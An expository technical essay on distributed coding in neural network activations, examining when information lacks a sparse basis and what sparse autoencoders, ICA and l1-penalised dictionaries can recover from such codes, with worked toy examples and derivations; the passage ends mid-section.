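# Distributed coding in neural activations: when information has no sparse basis

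## Local, sparse and distributed codes in neural activations

In distributed coding, many units of a network jointly represent each item, and each unit helps represent many items. In local coding, the opposite scheme, one unit represents one item. Neuroscientists and designers of artificial neural networks have argued over the two since at least the 1980s. The distinction matters again in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the numbers inside a trained network to try to work out how it reaches its outputs.

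Many tools for analyzing neural networks assume that a network's internal state can be broken down into a few meaningful parts from a large set. These tools recover a good deal but also miss a good deal. One proposed explanation for some of what they miss is a strong form of distributed coding, in which some information can't be broken down this way however the state is described. This hypothesis competes with several less exotic explanations.

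### Activations, directions and dictionaries

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. For each position in the input, a layer produces a list of numbers called the activation. In a language model, each position holds a token, which is a word or a piece of one. The activation is a vector $x$ in a space of $d$ dimensions, and in large language models $d$ is in the thousands. Much of the work on language models is about the residual stream of the transformer, the standard design for such models. The residual stream is a vector that each layer adds its output to and later layers read.

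Asking what each coordinate of $x$ stands for makes sense only in some layers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix $M$ and the weights that follow by $M^{-1}$, the coordinates change entirely but the model computes exactly what it did before, so nothing marks out the original axes. Other layers apply an activation function to each coordinate separately, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and this makes the axes special. A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture, the training or the data singles out from all rotations of them. Elhage and colleagues typically keep the word "neuron" for the axes of such a basis. In the toy examples below, as in older writing, a neuron is one unit of the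 network.

Researchers therefore often work with directions. A direction is a unit vector in activation space, and it may involve every neuron at once. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network assigns a direction to each feature of the input (French text, a dog's snout, the plural), and an activation is the weighted sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i$$

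where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ its strength. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) illustrates this with pictures: add a network's vector for an elephant to its vector for a pink ball, and the sum lies close to the vector for a picture that contains both. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear. The network may compute the features themselves in a highly nonlinear way.

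The formula allows the number of features $m$ to exceed the number of dimensions $d$. When it does, the features are in superposition, and their directions cannot all be perpendicular. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, state the usual conditions for superposition to work: most of the $a_i$ are zero on any one input, and the directions are nearly perpendicular. The inner product $\langle x, v_i \rangle$ then approximates $a_i$.

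A researcher who already has a property in mind can look for it with a linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled activation vectors $x$. The probe learns a weight vector $w$ and a threshold $t$, and predicts that the property is present when $\langle w, x \rangle > t$. The unit vector along $w$ is the property's readout direction.

Dictionary methods start without labels. A dictionary is a large set of directions, called atoms, from which one tries to rebuild every activation while using only a few atoms at a time. The main tool for learning one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose design follows from the two assumptions just described, as *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) sets out: linear representation gives the decoder its form, and superposition is the reason for having more atoms than dimensions. An SAE consists of an encoder,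 which turns the activation into a code $z$, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an estimate $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The function $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity such as the ReLU. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its atom. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) rescales the atoms to length one before every training step, so that the size of a latent measures how much of its atom the reconstruction contains. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the reconstruction term of the loss keeps the encoder from producing latents that don't preserve the information in the activation, while the opposing $\ell_1$ term, the sum of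 the latents' absolute values, keeps it from using many small latents on every input. Some designs drop the $\ell_1$ term and keep only the $k$ largest latents.

Two numbers summarise how well an SAE does. L0 is the average number of latents active on one activation. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations. An SAE with 16,000 latents, an L0 of 50 and an FVU of 0.2 rebuilds each activation from 50 atoms on average and misses a fifth of the variance. Neither number measures whether the atoms mean anything, and good scores on both do not show that the network itself uses those atoms. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives one reason: if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably tell them apart without further assumptions.

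### From single units to coloured shapes

*Distributed Representations*, a book chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), is the classic statement of the older debate. They wrote that a network with a local representation has one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps to represent many entities.

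Hinton and colleagues favoured distributed codes mainly because they help a network generalise. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If it has separate units for chimpanzees and gorillas, changing the connections of the chimpanzee unit does not affect the gorilla unit. If chimpanzees and gorillas are instead similar patterns over the same units, learning about chimpanzees automatically changes what the network infers about gorillas. The drawback is interference, because the same spillover between unrelated items causes errors. Perpendicular patterns would remove the interference, but also the generalisation. Hinton and colleagues also conceded that the distinction between local and distributed codes can blur. If activity spreads from a local unit to the units for similar concepts, many units end up active under either scheme.

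A small example devised by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe in 1989 makes these codes easier to compare. Chris Olah reused it in an informal note, *Distributed Representations* (2023). The example has sixteen items, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours, and every neuron is either on (1) or off (0).

In the local code, each of the sixteen items has its own neuron, such as one for red triangles and another for red squares. This code is unusually flexible, although it looks wasteful. It can represent a red circle and a blue square at once without confusion. A neuron in the next layer can also use a weighted sum to pick out any set of items, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles.

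The semi-local code has eight neurons, four for colours and four for shapes, so a red triangle switches on "red" and "triangle". A threshold on a weighted sum of these neurons cannot make the selection just described. The scores of a black circle and a white triangle add up to the same total as those of a black triangle and a white circle, because both totals contain the same four weights. The first pair therefore cannot both score above the threshold while the second pair both score below it. The code also cannot distinguish a red circle shown with a blue square from a blue circle shown with a red square, because both scenes switch on the same neurons. However, it needs fewer neurons than a local code, and whatever later layers learn about red applies to every red object.

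The semi-distributed code represents colour and shape separately, but no neuron is dedicated to a single colour or shape. In Olah's description, neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. One way to complete the scheme uses neurons A, B and C for colour, with the pattern 110 for green and 101, 011 and 111 for the other three colours. Neurons D, E and F encode shape in the same way. Neuron A alone is ambiguous, but the weighted sum $A + B - 2C$ identifies green because it equals 2 for green and 0 or less for the other colours.

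The highly distributed code uses only four neurons, because four binary digits give $2^4 = 16$ patterns, one for each item. If the patterns are assigned arbitrarily, a weighted sum of the neurons' activations generally can't distinguish the red items from the rest. Suppose the four red items have the patterns 0000, 0011, 1100 and 1111. Their average is (½, ½, ½, ½), and so is the average of the other twelve patterns. Any weighted sum therefore has the same average over both groups, so no threshold can separate them. Recovering "red" requires a nonlinear step.

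Olah argues that ranking the four codes from least to most distributed hides two different strategies, composition and superposition. Composition describes an item by several independent features, as the semi-local code does with colour and shape. Superposition represents more things than there are neurons, as the highly distributed code does with sixteen unrelated items. The two strategies compete for the same activation patterns, of which $m$ binary neurons have $2^m$. If $n$ yes-or-no features can occur in every combination, they need $2^n$ patterns, so $m$ neurons can represent only $m$ such features. Items that never occur together need just one pattern each, so the same neurons can represent $2^m$ of them. Twenty neurons can therefore represent 20 freely combining features or 1,048,576 mutually exclusive items.

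Mixtures are possible because real features rarely combine freely. Eight neurons have 256 patterns, but the semi-local code uses only sixteen of them for single objects, since no object is both entirely red and entirely green. The unused patterns leave room for other features, and results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, quantify how much. Elhage and colleagues report that recovering $n$ features of which at most $k$ are active takes on the order of $k \log(n/k)$ dimensions, which can be far fewer than $n$. This result underlies the hope that an SAE can find more features in an activation than the activation has dimensions.

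### Four meanings of "distributed"

Olah's distinction removes one confusion, but the term "distributed" is still too broad. *Local versus distributed* (2005), a commentary in the debate over localist models, argued that the terms "local" and "distributed" are open to misinterpretation and describe neural coding poorly. It helps to separate four kinds of code in activations, because information spread over many neurons may reflect any of them.

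The mildest form of distributed code is a rotated code. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, "French" with direction (0.6, 0.8) and "legal text" with direction (−0.8, 0.6). French at strength 5 gives the activation (3, 4), and legal text at strength 5 gives (−4, 3). Both neurons respond to both features, so neither has a clean meaning. Rotating the axes to match the two directions changes the activations to (5, 0) and (0, 5). Olah calls this sense of "distributed" trivial, since the rotation leaves the geometry unchanged. In many dimensions the effect can look dramatic. Elhage and colleagues point out that every neuron may help represent every input even when the code has no more features than dimensions, and so no superposition. A polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things, is therefore weak evidence of superposition. The forum post *superposition is not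 just neuron polysemanticity* was written to correct the conflation of the two.

In a superposed sparse code, no rotation can give every feature its own axis. For example, three features in two dimensions can have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, at strength 1, the inner products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU removes the two negative values. When the first two are active together at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature is read at half its true strength. When all three are active at equal strength, the activation is zero and the features cannot be recovered. The code therefore works as long as the features are rarely active together. The three directions form a dictionary that gives the code a sparse and meaningful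 description, and SAEs are designed to find such dictionaries.

A code has no preferred axes if, for example, its activations have three coordinates drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The points form a round cloud, and rotating the axes leaves the distribution unchanged. Keeping one coordinate and discarding the other two gives a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of two thirds, whichever axis is kept. If every point instead lay on one of three perpendicular lines, one coordinate per point would be enough to reconstruct the cloud with an FVU of zero, given the right axes. An overcomplete dictionary can lower the FVU for the round cloud, because with enough atoms, some atom will point close to any given activation. But those atoms are arbitrary, since rotating the whole dictionary by any angle would fit the cloud equally well. Covering the cloud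 takes relatively few atoms in three dimensions, but the number needed rises steeply as dimensions are added.

The last kind is a joint code, for which parity is the standard example. Take two coordinates, each +1 or −1, and let the property be whether they agree. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the property, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) lack it. Knowing one coordinate leaves the probability of agreement at one half. Both groups of points have the average (0, 0), so no linear probe can separate them, and the best one classifies three of the four points correctly. With three coordinates and the property "the product is +1", even knowing two coordinates gives no information about the property. A dictionary can still represent parity. The three coordinates allow only eight activations, and a dictionary with one atom for each corner of the cube reconstructs any of them from a single latent.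 Parity is then the sum of the four latents for the corners where the product is +1. However, the number of atoms doubles with each added coordinate and exceeds a million at twenty coordinates.

The joint code and the code without preferred axes are easy to confuse because no single coordinate looks informative in either, but different tools fail on them. In a round cloud, which has no preferred axes, a linear probe can read a point's position along any line, although no dictionary describes the cloud naturally. With a short parity, which is a joint code, the probe fails and the dictionary succeeds.

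### The strong claim and the readout direction

The hypothesis at issue concerns codes without preferred axes. A code is distributed in this strong sense when a subspace of many dimensions holds the information and no set of axes for that subspace, rotated or overcomplete, gives a description that is both sparse and meaningful. Sparsity alone is not enough, because giving every activation in a data set its own atom always produces a sparse description, but one that only lists the data.

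The strong claim, that the information has no sparse basis, is almost certainly false of whole activations. *ICA Lens* (2026) projected the residual-stream activations of three small language models (GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base) onto different sets of directions. The values stayed close to a bell curve along random directions, departed from it more along the atoms of published SAEs, and departed most along directions found by independent component analysis (ICA). If the activations formed a perfectly round cloud, the values would have the same distribution along every direction. The ICA result is partly built in, because ICA searches for the departures that the paper then measures, but SAEs are trained for a different objective and their atoms still stand out. The near-Gaussian values along random directions are only weak evidence for the strong claim, because a random direction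 mixes many features, and Elhage and colleagues note that a sum of many sparse variables looks Gaussian. The strong claim can therefore only concern some part or property of the activation, alongside others that do have sparse descriptions.

A concrete version of such a mixed activation comes from Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. They model the activation on a passage of step-by-step reasoning as

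$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is a single cue direction, for instance one that responds to the word "wait", and $g$ is a Gaussian vector spread evenly over $k-1$ further dimensions. The Gaussian part stands for everything that differs between equally good ways of writing out the same reasoning. Its total size is about $b$, so each of its coordinates is only about $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. With 400 such dimensions that is a twentieth of $b$. An $\ell_1$ penalty sets to zero every coordinate below a fixed threshold, so the more dimensions $g$ occupies, the less of it survives. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected energy recovered from $g$ shrinks exponentially in the number of dimensions when the penalty and $b$ are fixed, even if the dictionary contains exactly the right directions. The cue, which is concentrated in one coordinate, is comparatively easy to keep.

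They present this as a stylised motivation and don't claim that reasoning really has this form. Their experiments are consistent with this picture but don't establish it. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, they took the latents that best separated reasoning from other text and inserted a few associated tokens into text without reasoning. This activated between 45 and 90 percent of the latents. After further tests with counterexamples, no latent met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. This is good evidence that the selected latents respond largely to cues. It doesn't show whether the rest of the reasoning is represented in a round cloud, in features that the SAEs had not learned, or in no unified way at all.

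Any version of the strong claim also faces a logical problem, because "no direction carries it" cannot be true of a yes-or-no property that a linear probe can read. Suppose a probe with weight vector $w$ can tell formal from informal text. If we choose axes so that the first lies along $w$, the first coordinate alone carries the property, and the others can be ignored.

A direction that reads out a property need not be one of the atoms that make up the activation. In Thorpe's local code, a probe for "red" succeeds by adding up the four neurons for red items, yet, as Olah remarks, it would be odd to say that the code has a red feature. The activation is always one of sixteen item atoms and never contains a "red" atom. The same can happen in the round cloud. If the property is that the three coordinates have a positive sum, the direction (1, 1, 1) divided by $\sqrt{3}$ reads it without error.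 But the activations form the same bell curve along that direction as along every other, with no gap between the points that have the property and those that lack it. Training an SAE to reconstruct these activations does not favor this direction, so the absence of a matching latent would not be a fault in its training.

If later layers use the direction (1, 1, 1), however, the network's weights distinguish it from other directions, even if the shape of the data does not. Calling a yes-or-no property distributed is therefore a fairly limited claim that the activations do not reveal the axis, although the rest of the network may. If nothing downstream uses the direction, it is unclear in what sense the network represents the property rather than merely allowing an outsider to compute it.

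Wattenberg and Viégas give a hypothetical example in which the vector that best predicts a feature can differ from the vector that best changes the network's behaviour. A layer adds to each token's activation a transformed copy of the previous token's, so that $t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$, where $A$ is a rotation. If $v$ represents toxic content before this layer, two directions represent it afterwards, $v$ for the current token and $Av$ for the previous one. Depending on its training data, a probe may learn $Av$ or the sum $v + Av$, and either can predict toxicity well. But the network may give the two parts very different weights when it predicts the next word, and then the best vector for changing its behaviour is some other combination. Wattenberg and Viégas also cite reports of trained models in which the best predicting and steering vectors differ. These reports are consistent with this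 mechanism, but a probe that learned a mere correlation would produce the same mismatch.

The strong claim is easier to sustain for a property with many values. An object's position in a room, for example, takes three numbers to specify. Each yes-or-no question about that position (is it left of the door? is it nearer the window than the desk?) can have its own readout direction, and no three of those directions are more fundamental than any other three. A property with hundreds of independent degrees of freedom could fill a subspace of hundreds of dimensions in the same way. The claim is then about the whole subspace, so a good probe for one question does not refute it. Nonlinear properties such as parity avoid the difficulty because they have no linear readout direction, but they are joint codes, and a short joint code may still have a good dictionary.

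The instability of SAEs is sometimes a first hint of such a subspace. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared SAEs trained from different random starting points and found many latents that rarely reappeared across runs. Together, though, these latents occupied fairly low-dimensional subspaces that did reappear, as if each run used different axes for the same region. A code without preferred axes would produce this pattern. But a toy model in the same paper also produced it, even though the researchers had built definite features into the model, because the SAEs could locate those features only as a group.

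Four other explanations can account for information that an SAE fails to isolate. The missing features may be ordinary sparse features that are rare, so that a larger dictionary or more training data would find them. The information may lie on a low-dimensional curve, as the hour of the day might lie on a circle. An SAE would then break the circle into many small patches, even though two dimensions describe it completely. The network may use a nonlinear code, which is structured but not as a weighted sum. Or the leftover variance may be noise that no later layer uses, with no information to explain.

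## What sparse coding can and cannot do without preferred axes

To compare the strong claim with these alternatives, we need to work out what it predicts, which is easiest for an isotropic Gaussian distribution. This is the round cloud from the earlier example, extended from three dimensions to $m$. Each activation $x$ has $m$ coordinates, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A trained network is unlikely to produce exactly this distribution, but we can use it to calculate how ICA, a sparse dictionary and an $\ell_1$ penalty behave when the data have no preferred axes.

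### Rotational symmetry and Comon's theorem

Because the coordinates are independent, the density of the cloud is a product of $m$ bell curves:

$$p(x) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{m} e^{-x_i^2/2} = e^{-\lVert x \rVert^2/2}$$

The right-hand side depends only on the length of $x$, which a rotation preserves, so the coordinates along the rotated axes are again $m$ independent draws from the same bell curve. Two researchers who used different axes to describe the cloud would agree on every mean, correlation and other statistic, and collecting more data would not settle whose axes were right.

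*Characterization of Gaussian Tensor Ensembles* (Bonnin, 2026) starts from Maxwell's theorem that, in two or more dimensions, only a Gaussian distribution has both independent coordinates and rotational symmetry. Other distributions can be rotationally symmetric, but their coordinates depend on each other. For example, when points are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere, a large value in one coordinate limits how large the others can be.

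ICA assumes that the activations are linear mixtures $x = As$, where the entries of $s$ are independent sources and the columns of $A$ are the directions along which they enter the activation. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined the method as a search for the linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, restate his uniqueness result. When there are as many sources as dimensions and $A$ is invertible, the distribution of $x$ determines $A$, up to the order and scale of its columns, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian.

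An example with two sources shows why. Suppose $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent coin flips, each +1 or −1, and consider the rotated axes $s_1 + s_2$ and $s_1 - s_2$. The sum and difference are uncorrelated but not independent, because the difference is 0 whenever the sum is 2 or −2, and is 2 or −2 whenever the sum is 0. ICA can therefore reject the rotated axes. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are instead Gaussian with equal variance, the sum and difference are jointly Gaussian and uncorrelated, so they are independent, and ICA cannot distinguish the rotated axes from the original ones. The Darmois–Skitovich theorem, on which Comon's result rests, generalises the example. If two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums must be Gaussian.

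The problem remains when the variances are unequal. If two independent Gaussian sources of variance 1 enter along (2, 0) and (0, 1), they produce an elliptical cloud. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, correctly identifies the horizontal axis as the longest. But two such sources entering along (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71) produce the same ellipse, so finding its long axis does not determine which pair of sources generated the cloud.

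A Gaussian block in the activations need not stop a researcher from finding sparse sources mixed with it. The directions of the non-Gaussian sources are unique up to order and scale, no matter how many Gaussian sources there are, by a theorem that Wang and Seigal use in their proof. When $A$ is invertible, the data also determine the subspace that the Gaussian block occupies, but not the axes within it. Such a block could also exist alongside the strongly non-Gaussian directions that *ICA Lens* found in language models.

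Superposition needs more sources than dimensions, a case that Comon's theorem does not cover. If none of the sources is Gaussian, the directions are still unique as long as no two lie on the same line. Wang and Seigal show that when exactly one source is Gaussian, a typical choice of directions in $d$ dimensions is identifiable up to $d(d-1)/2$ sources, and identifiability fails once the number exceeds this by more than one. The language model Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions in its residual stream, so its limit is about 2.65 million sources, far above the size of most dictionaries. With two or more Gaussian sources, the directions are not unique, regardless of the total number of sources.

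All of this assumes fully independent sources, but the features of a text are often related. Legal vocabulary and long sentences, for example, tend to occur together. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) relaxes the assumption to pairwise mean independence, which means that knowing one source does not change the expected value of another. Under this weaker assumption, the data must meet conditions beyond non-Gaussian sources for the answer to be unique.

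### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Dictionary learning assumes sparsity instead of independence. Suppose every activation is exactly $x = Aa$, where the columns of $A$ are the atoms and the code $a$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) calls the sparse coding of a data set unique if every other $k$-sparse coding differs from it only in the order and scale of the atoms.

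Uniqueness first requires that different $k$-sparse codes produce different activations, which they do when every set of $2k$ atoms is linearly independent. If some set of $2k$ atoms were dependent, a weighted sum of them would equal zero, and moving half of the terms to the other side would give two different $k$-sparse codes for the same activation. The three directions at 120 degrees in the plane meet this condition when one feature is active at a time, because no two of them are parallel. They don't meet it when two features are active, because the first two directions add up to minus the third, which gives one activation two codes unless the coefficients have to be positive. At most $m$ vectors can be independent in $m$ dimensions, so this guarantee requires $k \le m/2$.

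The codes must also be varied enough, because features that always occur together cannot be told apart. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) proves that the dictionary is unique and stable if the codes are varied enough and the atoms meet a condition of this kind. Stable means that a little noise in the activations shifts the recovered atoms and codes only a little. According to *BLISS* (2026), recent work on dictionaries with no more atoms than dimensions states the requirement in terms of the geometry of the codes.

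Uniqueness in this sense concerns the best possible solution, which a training run may not find. *Dictionary Identification* (2009) studies learning with an $\ell_1$ penalty and asks separately whether the true dictionary is a local minimum of the cost and whether every local minimum is the true dictionary. Even if the true dictionary is a local minimum, training could still settle in a different one. A guarantee for a training algorithm is also meaningless if the features are not identifiable. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) makes this point before proving that its own SAE method recovers features under a particular statistical model.

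In practice, an encoder also needs atoms that overlap little, because an inner product with one atom includes a contribution from every other active atom. For $N$ atoms in $m$ dimensions, the average squared overlap cannot fall below $(N-m)/(m(N-1))$. With 16,384 atoms in 100 dimensions, this gives a typical overlap of about 0.10. If 12 atoms are active with equal strength and random signs, the inner product used to read one of them has a typical error of $\sqrt{11} \times 0.10$, or about a third of that atom's strength.

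*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that random directions come within 0.05 percent of this floor, so a dictionary's closeness to it does not by itself show that training found an efficient arrangement. Borobia and colleagues also measured 40 decoder matrices, 24 from published SAEs and 16 from the internal layers of a language model, this time using the best linear readout for each. All 40 had more cross-talk than random directions, by 0.6 to 20 percent. SAEs trained by the same recipe on a randomly initialised copy of one model stayed within 0.7 percent of the floor, so they attribute the excess to what the trained model had learned. This is some evidence of structure in trained activations, but the smallest excesses overlap with those from the random copy, and the measure does not show which atoms are meaningful.

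The round cloud violates the premise of the uniqueness theorems because its activations have no exact sparse codes. Activations built from $k$ atoms lie in a finite number of $k$-dimensional subspaces, which together have zero volume when $k < m$. *Denoising by Sparse Approximation* (Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues, 2006) illustrates the simplest case, a plane with one active atom. Three atoms give three lines, and most points are far from all of them. With a hundred atoms, almost every point is close to a line, although the lines still have no area. A sparse dictionary can therefore only approximate the activations in a round cloud, and how closely it does so depends on the number of atoms.

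### Counting atoms

Orthogonal axes are the weakest dictionary. In 100 dimensions, suppose we keep the ten largest coordinates of each activation, in absolute value, and set the rest to zero. One tenth of the values from a standard bell curve exceed $u = 1.645$ in absolute value, so these are roughly the coordinates that survive. Their share of the total energy, the sum of the squared coordinates, is

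$$2\left[u\,\varphi(u) + 1 - \Phi(u)\right] \approx 0.44$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. A tenth of the coordinates thus carries 44 percent of the energy, purely because some draws happen to be larger than others. The result is the same for every choice of orthogonal axes. Reaching 90 percent takes about 44 of the 100 coordinates.

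An overcomplete dictionary does better because each activation has more atoms to choose from. Consider $N$ atoms of which only one may be active. The activations within an angle $\theta$ of an atom occupy a cap on the sphere of directions, and the cap's share of the sphere's surface shrinks roughly as $\sin^{m-1}\theta$. The caps cover the sphere when $N \sin^{m-1}\theta$ is about 1. If we scale the best atom to fit the activation, the unexplained share of the energy is $\sin^2\theta$, so

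$$\text{FVU} \approx N^{-2/(m-1)}$$

For 16,384 atoms in 100 dimensions this is 0.82, so even the best atom leaves 82 percent of a typical activation unexplained. The estimate ignores constant factors, but it is close to a lower bound that Fletcher and colleagues prove for every possible dictionary. For the same number of atoms and dimensions, their bound implies that at least 78 percent remains unexplained. It also implies that a single-atom code that left only 10 percent unexplained would need a dictionary of more than $10^{48}$ atoms.

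A circle is far easier to cover. Sixteen evenly spaced atoms are 22.5 degrees apart, so every point on the circle is within 11.25 degrees of an atom. The unexplained share is 3.8 percent at worst and 1.3 percent on average. (The rough formula gives 0.4 percent because it leaves out constant factors, which matter in two dimensions.) Tiling means covering a continuous structure with many atoms that are each active on a small patch. If only one atom may be active at a time, tiling therefore takes few atoms for a circle but impractically many for a cloud of 100 dimensions.

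SAEs allow many active latents, which changes the result considerably. Jeong and Kim (2009), in *Sparse Linear Representation*, analyse a simple procedure that picks the atom closest to the activation, subtracts its contribution, picks the atom closest to the remainder, and so on. Each round multiplies the error by about the same factor, so after $K$ rounds

$$\text{FVU} \approx N^{-2K/m}$$

They prove that no method does better in the limit where $m$ grows, $K$ stays fixed and the dictionary grows exponentially with $m$. With $m = 100$ and $N = 16{,}384$, the formula gives 11.8 percent unexplained for 11 atoms and 9.7 percent for 12. The bound by Fletcher and colleagues, which doesn't need that limit, rules out reaching 90 percent with 10 or fewer atoms. So about 12 active atoms would explain 90 percent of a cloud with no structure, compared with about 44 orthogonal axes. An SAE would probably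 need more than 12, since its encoder chooses all latents in one pass instead of correcting the remainder step by step.

This calculation assumes that the whole dictionary is devoted to the round cloud. The number of atoms matters much less than the number of dimensions because it enters only through its logarithm. If only 1,000 atoms were available for the subspace, 17 active ones would still explain 90 percent. A cloud of 400 dimensions with 16,384 atoms would need about 48 active atoms, nearly as many as an SAE with an L0 of 50 activates on average for an entire input.

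These atoms work as entries in a code book. Describing a 100-dimensional Gaussian activation with an error of 10 percent takes at least $50 \log_2 10$, or about 166 bits. Choosing 12 atoms out of 16,384 provides up to 139 of those bits, which leaves roughly two bits for the strength of each atom. Most of the description is thus in the list of active atoms. As in three dimensions, rotating the whole code book would make no difference on average. Jeong and Kim remark that this kind of problem has no true representation, and that a good dictionary should offer several alternatives with similar errors.

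An arbitrary atom may still look meaningful. The activations that use it most strongly all lie in one region of the subspace, so if the subspace holds something like tone or topic, the corresponding texts will resemble each other, and a researcher who reads them could well find a label that fits. Another dictionary would divide the same subspace into different regions, whose labels would fit equally well. Plausible labels are therefore no better evidence of meaningful axes than good reconstruction is.

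Explained variance can also mislead when the activations do have a correct dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions, with 20 active on average, and trained SAEs with matching size and sparsity. They counted a feature as recovered if an SAE atom had a cosine above 0.8 with its true direction. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, which uses a fixed number of latents for every activation, recovered 99.9 percent, so the features were recoverable. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the fourth design recovered 43 percent and the others 7 to 9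 percent, although all four explained about 71 percent of the variance.

These scores are less surprising given the number of atoms. By the formula above, 20 well-chosen atoms from a well-spread dictionary of 3,200 could explain about 96 percent of the variance in a round cloud in 100 dimensions. Arbitrary code words could therefore easily reach 67 or 71 percent, at least with an ideal encoder.

Korznikov and colleagues extended the comparison to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B by training SAEs with some part kept random. In one version, each atom had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for fully trained ones, and scored nearly as well on an automated test of interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90). This is a useful warning about the metrics, but the atoms were less random than the constraint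 may suggest. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting direction. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the atoms had a lot of room to learn.

### How an $\ell_1$ penalty treats a high-dimensional part

The atom count assumes that the number of active atoms is fixed and the encoder can choose their strengths freely. An $\ell_1$ penalty also increases with the strengths, and the theorem of Ma and colleagues covers this case. Their model combines a cue of strength $a$ with a Gaussian part that has total size about $b$ and occupies $m$ dimensions. The dictionary is a fixed set of perpendicular unit vectors, one for the cue and one for each of the $m$ dimensions. The code minimises the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute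 values of its coefficients.

Because the atoms are perpendicular, each $z_i$ can be chosen separately to minimise $(x_i - z_i)^2 + \lambda |z_i|$. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best $z_i$ is zero if $|x_i|$ is at most $\lambda/2$, and otherwise is $x_i$ moved towards zero by $\lambda/2$. If the cue's value $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$, it therefore becomes $a - \lambda/2$, whatever the value of $m$.

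Measured in standard deviations of the Gaussian coordinates, $b/\sqrt{m}$ each, the threshold is

$$u = \frac{\lambda \sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

Adding up the squares of the entries that survive gives the expected energy of the code:

$$2b^2\left[(1+u^2)(1-\Phi(u)) - u\,\varphi(u)\right] \;\le\; b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}$$

The right-hand side is the bound in the theorem, and it follows from the standard inequality $1 - \Phi(u) \le \varphi(u)/u$. The bound declines exponentially in $m$ because $u^2$ is proportional to $m$ when $\lambda/b$ is fixed.

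The table uses $\lambda/b = 0.5$, which makes the threshold a quarter of $b$. It lists the bound, the exact value of the left-hand side, the variance the code explains, and the average number of coordinates that survive. The first three are shares of the Gaussian part's energy.

| Dimensions $m$ | Bound on code energy | Exact code energy | Variance explained | Surviving coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
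| 16 | 48% | 15% | 48% | 5.1 |
| 36 | 17% | 4.6% | 22% | 4.8 |
| 64 | 5.4% | 1.2% | 7.9% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 1.4% | 0.24% | 2.2% | 1.2 |

The bound is loose, by a factor of three at 16 dimensions and six at 100. It also limits the code's energy, which is much less than the variance explained because the penalty shrinks each surviving coordinate. At 100 dimensions the code explains 2.2 percent of the variance, more than the 1.4 percent one might infer from the theorem. Both energy and variance explained fall steeply as the number of dimensions grows. A cue with the same total size as the Gaussian part, $a = b$, keeps three quarters of its strength, and the code explains 94 percent of the cue's variance.

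The exponential decline depends on the penalty. Ma and colleagues also analyse codes that keep the $K$ largest coordinates and do not shrink them. Here the recovered share of the Gaussian part is at most

$$\frac{K}{m}\left(2\ln(2m) + 2\right)$$

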